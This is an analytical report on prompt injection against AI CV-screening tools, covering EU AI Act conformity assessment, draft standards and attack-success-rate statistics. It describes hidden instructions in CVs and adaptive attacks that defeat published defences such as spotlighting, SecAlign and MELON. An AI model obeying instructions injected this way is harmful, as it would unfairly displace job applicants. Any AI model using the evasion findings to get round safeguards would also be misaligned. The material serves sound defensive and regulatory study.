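These links help a security team find related advice, but the linked entries don't always cover the same events. For example, OWASP's LLM01 includes jailbreaks and the innocent use of templates with hidden text, but MITRE's T0051 includes neither.

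Saxton (2026), in *EU AI Act*, mapped 31 items from the Act to controls he wrote for organisations adopting AI. He found that the controls met 17 items directly and 13 in part, and he left one out of scope. For Article 25, he notes that the controls would detect when an organisation becomes a provider but don't cover the written agreements it would then need with suppliers. He drafted the mapping with AI assistance and reviewed it himself, so the 17 direct matches need an outside check.

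A mapping can prove at best that two texts deal with the same subject, not that an organisation following one satisfies the other, much less that its controls stop an attack. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) suggests making more demanding use of NIST's Generative AI Profile by turning its actions into objectives and acceptance criteria for a red team. The CV tests do this by replacing "evaluate security" with a count of planted instructions that reach the top ten.

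### An attempt to measure the gaps

In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what the frameworks leave out. They examined NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a data protection toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and ALTAI, a voluntary EU checklist from 2020 that predates the AI Act. Five researchers read the documents line by line and recorded each passage that could weaken security if an organisation followed it as written. They rated the probability and severity of each concern, and four industry experts checked a selection.

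The researchers found 136 concerns: 78 in NIST's framework, 30 in the ICO toolkit and 28 in ALTAI. They report that NIST's framework leaves 69.23% of the identified risks unaddressed, compared with 75% for ALTAI and 80% for the ICO toolkit.

These percentages show what share of their own criticisms Madhavan and colleagues considered serious. They count a concern as "unaddressed" if they rated it high or extremely high, then divide the number of unaddressed concerns by the total they found in that document. The result doesn't measure how many known attacks a framework fails to cover, and adding a few trivial criticisms would lower the percentage and make the framework look safer.

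The figures also disagree with the paper's own counts. In the text, 49 of the 78 concerns about NIST's framework (63%) have one of the two highest ratings. The same calculation gives 63% for the ICO toolkit and 61% for ALTAI, so the large differences between the three disappear. One of the paper's tables swaps the counts for NIST and ALTAI. The abstract of the July 2025 revision by Madhavan and colleagues repeats the original figures for NIST and the toolkit.

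Two of the other scores have a more basic problem. The Root Cause Vulnerability Score divides a document's total risk among causes such as vague wording and under-defined processes. The paper compares the average score for each document, but the shares always add up to one, so the average depends only on the number of causes. It is 0.33 for ALTAI, which had three causes, and 0.25 for the other two documents, which had four. The Attack Vector Potential Index multiplies each cause's share of the concerns by its share of the risk and adds the results. A document with one minor concern would get the maximum score of 1, so ALTAI's 0.51 mainly shows that its concerns were concentrated in one category.

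The individual criticisms are more useful than the scores. For example, the researchers object that NIST leaves "acceptable limits" undefined, which lets the employer choose its own pass mark. The study can't show how well current guidance deals with prompt injection, because it ended in May 2024, two months before NIST published the Generative AI Profile. It also didn't examine OWASP, ATLAS, ISO/IEC 42001 or the AI Act. A better measure would start with a list of attacks and check how many succeed against organisations that follow each framework.

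### Self-chosen risk tolerance and the legal minimum

Under the AI Act, an authority can reject a risk limit that a vendor chose under NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. The texts don't contradict each other, because an organisation can choose any limit at least as strict as the law requires. NIST's framework also expects organisations to understand and manage their legal requirements.

In the earlier examples, the employer accepted one success in 50 planted instructions and the vendor accepted two in 100, which is the same rate. If an authority decided this rate was too high for a hiring tool, the vendor would have to improve the assistant even though its customer was satisfied. A manager's signature accepting the residual risk is evidence that someone considered it, but it doesn't determine whether the risk is lawful.

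### Containment and built-in resilience

OWASP advises developers to assume that an attacker will fool the model, while Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to make the system resilient. The two differ only in emphasis, because Article 15 applies to the whole system, and a provider that limits what a fooled model can do also makes the system more resilient.

The employer has less freedom to contain an attack than OWASP's advice might suggest. It must follow the vendor's instructions, and a major change to the assistant's safeguards could make the employer a provider. But it can still remove the assistant's access to email, check CVs before upload and have recruiters read them. Article 26 expressly lets the employer organise its own staff and resources when it carries out the vendor's oversight measures.

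Permission settings do little to protect an assistant that only produces scores. The Act's emphasis on the provider suits that case better, because only the vendor can change how the assistant extracts and processes text. If the vendor relies on recruiters to notice hidden text and the recruiters rely on the vendor's filter, nobody may check for it.

### Detailed logs and data minimisation

Detailed logs help the employer investigate an injection, but CVs contain a lot of personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets organisations keep only the personal data they need for their purpose, and only for as long as they need it.

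The AI Act and the GDPR don't contradict each other on logging. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. It doesn't require the logs to contain the full text of every CV. The GDPR requires appropriate security, which is a good reason to keep some records.

Investigating attacks still conflicts in practice with protecting applicants' privacy. The employer could log the score, the model version, any mismatch between the extracted and visible text, and a digital fingerprint that identifies the file without revealing its contents. It could keep the CV itself only in the recruitment file, with restricted access and a deletion date. If someone discovered a new way to hide instructions after that date, the employer couldn't search the deleted CVs for it. Article 26 already requires the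 employer to use the vendor's information in its data protection impact assessment, where it can also record its reasons for accepting this loss.

### Frequent updates and a fixed assessed version

Security guidance favours frequent updates because attackers change their methods. But a conformity assessment describes a system at a particular time, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. This is the closest the texts come to a contradiction, because Article 15 itself requires the vendor to keep the assistant resilient throughout its life.

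Under the Act's definition of substantial modification, a provider can avoid a new assessment for planned updates by describing them in the original one, along with the tests each update must pass and the limits it must stay within. For systems that continue to learn after release, the Act expressly exempts changes that the provider determined in advance. The Blue Guide also treats software updates as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. Even when a new assessment is necessary, the provider needn't repeat tests on parts that the change didn't affect.

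A new language model is harder to plan for because the vendor may not know how it will respond to hidden instructions until it tests it. CERRE leaves open whether replacing the model is a substantial modification. It recommends keeping routine updates outside the rule so that providers aren't afraid to improve their products. Apple and Microsoft, which would both benefit from that reading, were among the members that gave support or input to the project, but the concern about discouraging improvements is fair. As a possible safeguard, CERRE suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification.

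That check could still miss problems between products. CERRE describes a hospital where one vendor updates a system that rates patients' surgical risk. The update follows an approved plan, but two other systems use the ratings and may now receive values outside the range their vendors tested. A similar problem could arise if the employer used one company's software to extract text from CVs and another's to rank them. If an update allowed the extractor to read words in photographs, applicants would have a new way to send instructions to the ranking model, even though the ranking model's vendor had changed nothing. The employer may be the only party that knows the two products are used together, so it should repeat its tests with planted instructions whenever either one changes.

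## How a high-risk system would be assessed for resilience

The vendor will normally assess its own CV assistant, because the AI Act doesn't require an outside examiner for recruitment tools. The vendor must complete this conformity assessment before selling the product. A national authority could be the first outsider to read the test reports, long after employers have started using the assistant.

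### Who carries out the assessment

Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of high-risk use. For seven of them, including employment, Article 43 prescribes a procedure called internal control:

1. The vendor checks that its quality management system meets Article 17.
2. It examines the technical documentation to decide whether the assistant meets the high-risk requirements, including Article 15.
3. It confirms that its development process and monitoring plan match the documentation.

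The vendor then signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the assistant in an EU database. The Act's recitals justify this light procedure partly because professional certifiers' experience is mainly in product safety. They describe it as suitable at least for an initial phase, and Article 43 lets the Commission later require outside assessment in these seven areas.

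High-risk biometric systems, such as those used for face recognition, are the exception. Their providers can choose internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications (technical rules that the Commission can adopt when suitable standards are missing). Otherwise they must use a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has designated. If the notified body isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run its own, which isn't required for a CV assistant before it goes on sale.

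High-risk AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through the procedure for that product. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus that amended the Act, explains that this doesn't automatically require a notified body. If the law on the product lets a manufacturer rely on harmonised standards instead, the manufacturer keeps that choice when it adds AI. A system that is part of a regulated product and also has an Annex III use follows the product's procedure.

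The Omnibus also lets notified bodies that already assess regulated products assess the AI in them, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the high-risk rules start to apply to such products. Manufacturers whose notified body hasn't been designated under the AI Act by then could have to find another assessor just as demand rises.

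### Checks after the sale

Once the CV assistant is on the market, the national market surveillance authority can ask for the technical documentation and the data behind the product. It can also demand the source code if other checks aren't enough to judge compliance. If the authority finds that the assistant breaches the Act and endangers fundamental rights, it can order the vendor to correct, withdraw or recall the product within at most 15 working days. Article 82 lets the authority require action even if the assistant complies with the Act but still endangers fundamental rights, so a signed declaration doesn't protect the vendor from later orders.

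The AI Office takes over supervision from the national authority when the same corporate group developed both the model and the product. According to the European Union's recitals, it also supervises AI built into a very large online platform, which could include a CV-ranking feature on a big professional network. A vendor bought by its model supplier could therefore get a new supervisor even if its product stayed the same. The employer would remain under national supervision unless it also belonged to that group. When national authorities ask the AI Office to act on a system it supervises, the Office has four months to tell them whether it will.

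An authority that waits for complaints will probably see few about prompt injection, because a displaced candidate doesn't know anything went wrong. Under Article 77, equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests when the documents don't show whether someone has breached those rights. Otherwise, outside checks on recruitment tools depend mainly on how often authorities ask for files on their own initiative.

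### The Cyber Resilience Act route

Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI system that meets that law's essential requirements counts as complying with the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15 of the AI Act. The European Union used the Omnibus to repeat this rule in the AI Act so that it is easier to find, without changing how the two laws interact.

The rule applies only to the extent that the declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act covers what Article 15 requires. A declaration based on encrypted connections and timely software updates wouldn't show that the assistant resists an instruction in a CV. The vendor would still have to test the assistant against that attack and record the result, though this route could save it duplicate paperwork.

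The route may not be open to every vendor either. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* describes a scope that includes software such as browsers and password managers, along with remote data processing that supports a product's functions. A CV assistant that recruiters install on their computers would probably qualify, but one they reach only through a website might not, because there may be no product for the remote processing to support.

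The Cyber Resilience Act can require an outside assessment of cybersecurity for products it classes as important or critical, even where the AI Act allows internal control. A recruitment tool is unlikely to be in either class.

The first technical standard for this route appeared on 18 November 2026 and sets out general principles for managing cybersecurity from design to the end of support. More than 30 others are in preparation.

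### The delayed standard for Article 15(5)

Assessment under the AI Act itself also lacks a finished cybersecurity standard. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to produce standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025, according to Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service.

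CEN and CENELEC wrote the draft standard prEN 18282 to support Article 15(5), the AI Act's cybersecurity paragraph. They sent it out for public enquiry in May 2026, more than eight months behind schedule, and the Lithuanian and German standards bodies took comments until mid-July. The draft's catalogue entry listed a forecast publication date of 12 January 2027. Marcelin reported that, as of 21 October 2026, only one AI Act standard had reached the Official Journal and the rest were still in development.

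The published standard is EN 18286, on quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert, Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 cited it. Following EN 18286 doesn't give a vendor a presumption of conformity with Article 15.

To speed up the remaining work, CEN and CENELEC have decided that a draft can skip the formal vote if it gets a positive result at the enquiry (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The committee then deals with comments from the enquiry in the next version. If prEN 18282 skips the vote, a flaw reported in June 2026 could remain in the first edition. The broad definition of data poisoning might be one example.

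According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission submits a published standard for citation only after checking whether it accurately reflects the law. CEN-CENELEC announced EN 18286 on 30 July 2026, and its citation took effect about eleven weeks later. At the same pace, a cybersecurity standard published on 12 January 2027 would be cited by the end of March, eight months before the duties on recruitment tools begin. This timing is unreliable, given the two missed deadlines.

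The duties will start on 2 December 2027 even if no standard is ready. The CV vendor could still use internal control, but Annex IV would require it to describe in detail the solutions it adopted in place of a standard. The Commission could adopt common specifications to fill the gap. Without either standards or common specifications, a biometric provider would need a notified body.

The vendor could follow the draft voluntarily in the meantime, and an authority might regard that as evidence of care. Doing so would have no special legal effect, since CEN and CENELEC warn readers on the draft's cover not to refer to it as a European Standard.

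Once finished, prEN 18282 would cover only part of the assessment. The vendor's CV assistant must also meet Articles 9 and 12 to 14, which cover risk management, logging, transparency and human oversight. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists draft standards on all four subjects as still under development. The risk management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to enquiry in the same month as prEN 18282.

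### What the draft contains

The draft covers only AI-specific cybersecurity problems, and providers are expected to use other standards for ordinary computer security. A general clause covers the provider's cybersecurity framework, and the headings after it follow the order of an assessment. The questions in the table are examples for the CV assistant, not requirements from the draft.

| Clause | Subject | A question for the CV vendor |
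|---|---|---|
| 6 | Relevant circumstances | Whose text reaches the model, and what do employers do with the score? |
| 7 | Vulnerabilities | Which features of the assistant could an applicant exploit? |
| 8 | Threats | Who might try, and how? |
| 9 | Risks | How likely is each attack, whom would it harm, and is the risk acceptable? |
| 10 | Measures | What will the vendor do about it? |
| 11 | Testing and acceptance criteria | Do the measures work well enough to release the product? |
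| 12 | Documentation and instructions for use | What must an authority and the employer know? |

Clause 10 has separate headings for prevention, detection, response, resolution and control for each item on Article 15's list, from data poisoning to model flaws, but threats to generative AI share one clause, 10.6, with no subheadings. That clause starts on page 35 and the next starts on page 36, so it can hardly be much longer than a page. The testing clause names poisoning, adversarial and confidentiality tests, but has no separate heading for generative AI.

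This balance seems odd for products built on language models, but a short clause may still contain a strict requirement. The vendor also has reason to read the part on evasion, because the draft defines evasion broadly enough to include the white line. The vendor could reasonably organise its defences against prompt injection under the same five headings.

CEN and CENELEC also set out four principles for applying the draft. First, providers can use it for systems that aren't high-risk. Second, it doesn't replace other requirements such as human oversight. Third, some techniques are immature or unavailable for certain systems, so where a technique is not "reasonably attainable", the provider can use alternative measures if it justifies them in the technical documentation. Fourth, nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks, and the draft offers no guarantee against every attack.

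These principles suit prompt injection, but a vendor could abuse the third by calling a technique unattainable when it is only expensive. An authority can check the vendor's written justification. If three competing products already compare extracted text with the visible page, the vendor will struggle to explain why its own product can't.

The draft's limits could also leave two gaps in the CV case. The white line enters through the program that extracts text from the PDF, but that program is arguably ordinary software, whose security the draft leaves to other standards. Also, a note to the definition of cybersecurity risk describes the harm as falling on "an organization". A vendor that read the note literally might count its own lost sales but not the harm to the candidate in eleventh place. The draft's introduction mentions harm to fundamental rights, and Article 9 requires the vendor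 to consider such harm regardless of the note.

### The vendor's assessment of the CV assistant

In this example, the vendor follows the draft's order. The design choices and figures are invented because neither the Act nor any published standard supplies them.

**Circumstances.** The assistant reads CVs that strangers submit as PDFs and scores each one separately out of 100. It has no access to email. The vendor's customers process a million CVs a year, and most recruiters read only the top of the ranking.

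**Vulnerabilities.** The extraction program picks up text that a person can't see, including words in photographs. The language model may treat a sentence in a CV as an instruction. Recruiters who never look below the top ten won't notice a good candidate wrongly ranked lower.

The most likely attacker is an applicant who has copied a trick from social media. A more capable one might open a trial account and adjust a CV until the score rises. The draft has a heading for assumptions about what attackers know, so the vendor should record which of these attackers its tests represent. It also lists the applicant who unknowingly uses a template with hidden text, although that case belongs under robustness.

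**Risks.** At the rates Zhang and colleagues found, about 10,000 of the million CVs would contain hidden injections, and fewer than 1,000 would contain an explicit command. The vendor rates the severity high, as it did in its ISO/IEC 42001 risk register.

**Measures.** The vendor chooses one for each of Article 15's five verbs:

- **Prevent:** the software removes any text that isn't visible on the page before the model reads the CV.
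- **Detect:** it flags each CV from which it has removed text.
- **Respond:** it withholds the score of a flagged CV and sends the file to a recruiter.
- **Resolve:** after a confirmed attack, the vendor fixes the weakness, rescores the affected applications and adds the attack to its tests.
- **Control:** the separate scoring of each CV keeps one applicant's instruction from changing another's score.

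**Testing.** Before testing, the vendor decides that an attack succeeds if it raises a CV's score by ten points or more, and that no more than one attack in 50 may succeed for each way of delivering an injected instruction. The vendor then writes 200 weak fictional CVs and adds an instruction to each.

| Where the instruction is | Successes allowed | First version | Redesigned version |
|---|---|---|---|
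| White type | 1 in 50 | 0 | 0 |
| File metadata | 1 in 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Photograph | 1 in 50 | 2 | 0 |
| Plain view | 1 in 50 | 7 | 1 |

The first version fails on photographs and visible text. The vendor stops extracting words from photographs and splits the assistant in two, so that one model fills in a fixed form and another scores it. The redesigned version passes a second round, for which the vendor writes new test instructions because repeating the old ones would show only that it had fixed those particular failures.

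The vendor also tests 1,000 ordinary CVs that contain no instructions. The software wrongly flags eight, within the limit of ten that the vendor had set. But the assistant now agrees with experienced recruiters on 90% of CVs, down from 92%, because the form leaves out some unusual experience. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy as well as security, so the vendor must explain why it considers the added security worth the loss of accuracy.

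### What the file and the instructions would contain

The technical documentation should let an authority reconstruct the vendor's decisions without having to trust its summary. For prompt injection, it would include:

- a diagram showing every point where an applicant's text enters the system;
- the vulnerabilities and threats the vendor considered, including those it dismissed and why;
- the limit for successful attacks, with its reasons and a date earlier than the tests;
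- all the test CVs and their scores, including the failed first round;
- the exact versions of the extraction program and both models, with what the model supplier disclosed about them;
- signed test reports and the plan for monitoring the assistant after sale;
- any standards the vendor applied, and a detailed description of its solutions where it applied none.

An authority would probably think better of a file that includes the failed round, because it shows that the test could detect a weakness and that the vendor acted on the result.

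The instructions for use should tell the employer that one in 50 visible instructions still raised a score in testing, and that the 90% accuracy figure comes from CVs without planted instructions. Recruiters should read every flagged CV themselves, read each shortlisted CV in full and check a sample of lower-ranked CVs. The employer should upload the original PDFs, because converting them to plain text first would remove the evidence of which text was visible. It should also ask the vendor before connecting the assistant to email. The instructions should say where to report a suspicious application.

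### What could lead an authority to reject the assessment

No authority has yet ruled on a recruitment tool's resilience under Article 15, so the likely grounds for rejecting one can only be inferred from the Act's requirements. One successful attack wouldn't be enough to reject the tool, since the vendor has disclosed that some attacks succeed. An authority would have stronger grounds if it found a fault in how the vendor reached its conclusion.

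The clearest fault would be replacing a language model after the second round without repeating the tests, because the results would then apply to an assistant that customers no longer use. Raising a limit from one to seven after seeing the first results would be nearly as hard to defend, because Article 9 requires the vendor to set thresholds in advance.

An authority could also object that the vendor left some attack methods untested. MITRE, OWASP and the new ISO/IEC 27090 all describe prompt injection publicly, and MITRE's catalogue includes text hidden in images. A vendor that tested only white text couldn't plausibly call the other methods unforeseeable.

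The vendor's instructions for use might fail the assessment even if the product passed. The vendor would have breached Article 13 if it knew about the visible-text weakness and told employers only that the assistant "includes protection against prompt injection". An employer who read that might decide that nobody needs to read the shortlisted CVs in full.

The case is harder when the file is complete and honest but the authority considers the vendor's limit too generous. If the vendor had allowed ten successful attacks in 50, given its reasons and met the limit, the authority would have to decide for itself what level of resilience is appropriate.

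### "Appropriate" and "state of the art"

The appropriate level of resilience depends partly on the state of the art, a term the Act doesn't define. EN 45020, a European standard on the vocabulary of standardisation, defines it as the stage of technical capability reached at a given time, based on consolidated findings of science, technology and experience. An authority could fairly expect a vendor to compare extracted text with the visible page, because the technique is simple and researchers have already applied it to real CVs. But the definition requires consolidated findings, and ASIDE, the technique that marks data inside the model, is still experimental, so a vendor could reasonably wait for more evidence before adopting it.

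For comparison, the Omnibus bans AI systems that foreseeably generate intimate images of people without their consent, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce in each specific case the likelihood" of such images. The provider must also account for foreseeable attempts to get around the safeguards.

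That test doesn't apply to Article 15, but an authority could borrow its reasoning. The CV vendor would then have to show that its defences are as good as those available to competent developers and that they work in its own product. Buying a well-known injection filter would meet the first requirement, but not the second if applicants could get past the filter by rewording a sentence.

A product whose defences match the state of the art could still fail the assessment, because Article 9 separately requires the remaining risk to be acceptable. If every available defence let a fifth of visible instructions succeed, a vendor using the best one would have done what was technically possible. An authority might accept that product if recruiters read all the applications and used the scores only to decide the reading order, but refuse it if it rejected people automatically. After a refusal, the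 vendor would have to change the product's purpose or keep it off the market, which is close to David C's advice that a language model is sometimes the wrong tool.

### The objection to self-set pass marks

Under internal control, the company that sells the system also designs the test, sets the limit for passing, judges the result and signs the declaration. Critics can reasonably object that this is a conflict of interest, because a stricter limit would delay the company's sales.

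A provider that assesses its own system must keep the documentation for ten years and faces a large fine if the authorities find its tests too weak. EU product law relies on manufacturers' own declarations for many other goods. A notified body would be more independent, but it would still have to use its own judgement because there is no legal or technical threshold to apply. The main weakness of the system is that the authorities may never check the provider's assessment.

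A harmonised standard could help by setting the same criteria for every vendor. CEN and CENELEC say in the scope of prEN 18282 that it provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution achieves its goal, and clause 11.9 covers acceptance criteria. But that clause shares a single page with four other headings, so it is unlikely to contain numerical limits for products as different as CV assistants and medical devices. It more likely describes how vendors should set and justify their own. If so, vendors would still choose their limits but would have to explain them more carefully.

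If a standard set the limit, it would also matter who writes the standard. European Commission representatives attend the committees' meetings but don't draft the text, according to the Commission's FAQ. The Commission has told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that manufacturers relying on a cited standard are "automatically deemed compliant" with the corresponding law. A committee's choice of criteria can therefore matter almost as much as the wording of the Act.

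The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025 into how the Commission oversees this work. The case record published with the European Commission's (2026) reply lists a decision on 25 November 2026 and no finding of maladministration, but the European Ombudsman still called for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Openness would be especially valuable for a pass mark in hiring, because job applicants are unlikely to follow a technical committee's work.

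A common limit set by a committee would still be better than private limits set by each vendor, since outsiders could at least read and criticise it. Until one exists, authorities could ask every large CV vendor for its limit, its results and its assistant's response to the same set of planted instructions. If one vendor allowed ten successful attacks in 50 and its competitors allowed only one, it would have to justify the difference.

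## Can testing show that a system resists prompt injection?

Testing can show that a system is weak, or that one version resists the same attacks better than another, but not that the system will resist someone who studies it and changes the attack after each failure. This limits what an authority can conclude from the CV vendor's file, where the main evidence is an attack success rate (the share of test attempts that achieve the attacker's goal).

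### Two views of the attack success rate

A success rate gives an authority something to compare with the "probabilistic thresholds" in Article 9 of the EU AI Act. Without one, the authority would have only the vendor's description of its defences. The rate may also predict fairly well how often ordinary cheating will succeed. Most applicants who hide text in a CV are not skilled attackers, and few of those in Zhang and colleagues' study included an instruction, so a test that uses tricks from social media would resemble much of what the assistant will encounter.

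An attack success rate depends on the attacks in the test as much as on the system. Adaptive attacks, which are designed or adjusted to beat a particular defence, can succeed even when every familiar attack fails.

The experiments mostly support the objection, though they usually give attackers more time and feedback than a job applicant has.

### Attacks written for the system under test

In January 2025, the US government's CAISI showed how much the choice of attack matters. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated environments from ETH Zurich. In each test, an agent doing an ordinary task, such as handling email, comes across malicious instructions in the data it reads. The agent ran on a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that was among the best at resisting AgentDojo's attacks.

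The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some tasks and measuring them on others. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time against the same model. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated environments that the testers hadn't used to develop them.

Nine months later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations ran similar tests on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection (*The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025). They used automated searches that repeatedly score an input's result and adjust the input, and ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks beat most of them more than 90% of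 the time.

Two of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks trusted text with special tokens, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained on example attacks, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The search also got past three of the four separate detectors more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time.

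The defence MELON runs an agent a second time without the user's request and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. An automated search for attacks beat MELON 76% of the time without knowing how it worked and 95% of the time with full knowledge. In a selected group of scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A vendor whose automated test finds no successful attacks therefore still has reason to hire human testers.

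Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and didn't try to measure how hard each defence was to break. They also warned against comparing the defences by their scores, because the tests differed. Their 95% figure doesn't predict how often applicants will succeed, since an applicant normally submits one CV and never sees the score. But an attacker with a trial account could post a working trick online, and applicants with no technical skill could use it the same day.

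### Public contests

In a 2025 contest run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, almost 2,000 people competed for prizes by attacking 22 models. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 made a model break a policy. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports an average success rate of 27.1% for indirect injection and 5.7% for direct injection. The CV attack is indirect, so a vendor that tested only what recruiters type would miss the type of attack that succeeded more often.

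The paper's average for both kinds together is 12.7%. But 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is about 3.4%, so the two calculations must count or weight attempts differently. A vendor could make its product look several times safer by choosing the method that gives the lower figure.

The organisers also reran a selection of the successful attacks. With ten tries, the success rate approached 100% for most models, and the attacks worked on some models that had not been in the contest.

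Participants in Gray Swan's next large contest on indirect injection had to make an agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. According to Dziemian (2026), 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of these, 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded, including at least one against every model. The lower rate doesn't show that models had improved, because the rules and tasks were different.

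CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* supports using success rates for some comparisons. The 13 models differed sharply in how often attacks succeeded, and the more capable ones weren't consistently harder to fool. CAISI also found that attacks on the more resistant models tended to work on the less resistant ones, but not the reverse. If the CV vendor tries tricks that fooled a cheap model on its better one and they fail, it has learned very little about the better model's resistance.

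Gray Swan relaunched its contests for agents in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that success rates per attempt in the contest of 16 to 27 November ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These contests collect jailbreaks as well as injections, so the figures aren't injection rates. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants succeeded in any attempt, so an average over all attempts can also understate how often the best attackers succeed.

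### Results from the model developers

Developers publish their own figures in system cards, which describe a model's safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives results from two tests of indirect injection. In OpenAI's internal test, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's contests, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed fell from 27.0% to 8.5%.

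OpenAI's internal test suggests that failures fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%, while Gray Swan's suggests a factor of about three. One likely reason for the gap is that OpenAI's test used GPT-Red, an automated attacker that the company had also used to train the model. An authority should give more weight to the Gray Swan result, because those attacks came from outside OpenAI. Neither figure is the probability of a breach in real use. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* made the same point about this kind of test.

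Anthropic's results vary greatly with the product around the model. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. More recent models have done better on some tests, and Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark.

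The evidence for Google's models comes from outside testers. In late 2025, Gray Swan recorded attack success rates as high as 92% for models such as Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The newer Gemini 4 Carbon appears much harder to fool. According to PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, the company's own benchmark is the only one known to have produced a successful attack on that model. PromptArmor has a commercial reason to advertise this, but if it is right, using a different set of attacks was enough to raise the measured success rate above zero.

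An employer can't rank suppliers by comparing these percentages. VentureBeat compared the tests in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 with those in an Anthropic system card. OpenAI's covered one kind of tool and used attacks OpenAI already knew. Anthropic's covered four settings and used an attacker that adapted to the model's responses, so a safer model could easily have a higher attack success rate there. OpenAI has since retired its older test because recent models score almost perfectly on it.

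These tests mostly concern agents that leak data or take harmful actions. They don't measure whether a sentence in a CV adds ten points to the applicant's score, so the vendor has to test its own product for that.

### From one attempt to 200

Even a low success rate matters if there are many attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With a 1% success rate and 200 hostile CVs, that chance is about 87%.

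An employer filling one post won't receive 200 hostile CVs. At the rate Zhang and colleagues found, a vendor whose customers process a million CVs a year would need at least ten weeks to receive 200 with explicit hidden commands. Counting CVs with visible commands as well would shorten that time.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the outcome of one attempt doesn't affect the next. Published results don't fit those assumptions. The last column of the table applies the formula to the success rate for one attempt.

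| Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five harmful tasks (CAISI) | 57% | 80% after 25 | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| The same benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a screen, without safeguards (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Over 99.9% |

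The formula predicts too many successes because some attacks are much more likely to work than others. Suppose half of a vendor's test instructions never work and the other half work 2% of the time. The average success rate is 1%, from which the formula gives an 87% chance that a randomly chosen instruction works at least once in 200 tries. The actual chance is about 49%, because repeating an instruction that never works doesn't help. Similarly, 200 applicants who copy one sentence from TikTok are closer to one attacker with 200 tries than to 200 attackers who each write their own instruction.

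The formula has the opposite error when the attacker adapts. It predicts too few successes because it is based on the first attempt, and someone who learns from each failure has a better chance on the fiftieth. If the attacker publishes a technique that works, the success rate also rises for everyone who copies it, and the 1% in the vendor's file is no longer accurate.

Averages can also hide differences in harm. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to copying a user's files and demanding a ransom, and their success rates varied widely around the 57% average. For the CV assistant, a planted instruction that adds ten points to a CV's score probably changes nothing if the score was 20, but if it was just below the shortlist cutoff, another applicant could lose an interview.

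### No successes in 300 trials

Suppose the vendor tries 300 planted instructions and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, this would happen only about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 1%. The "rule of three" approximates this bound by dividing three by the number of trials.

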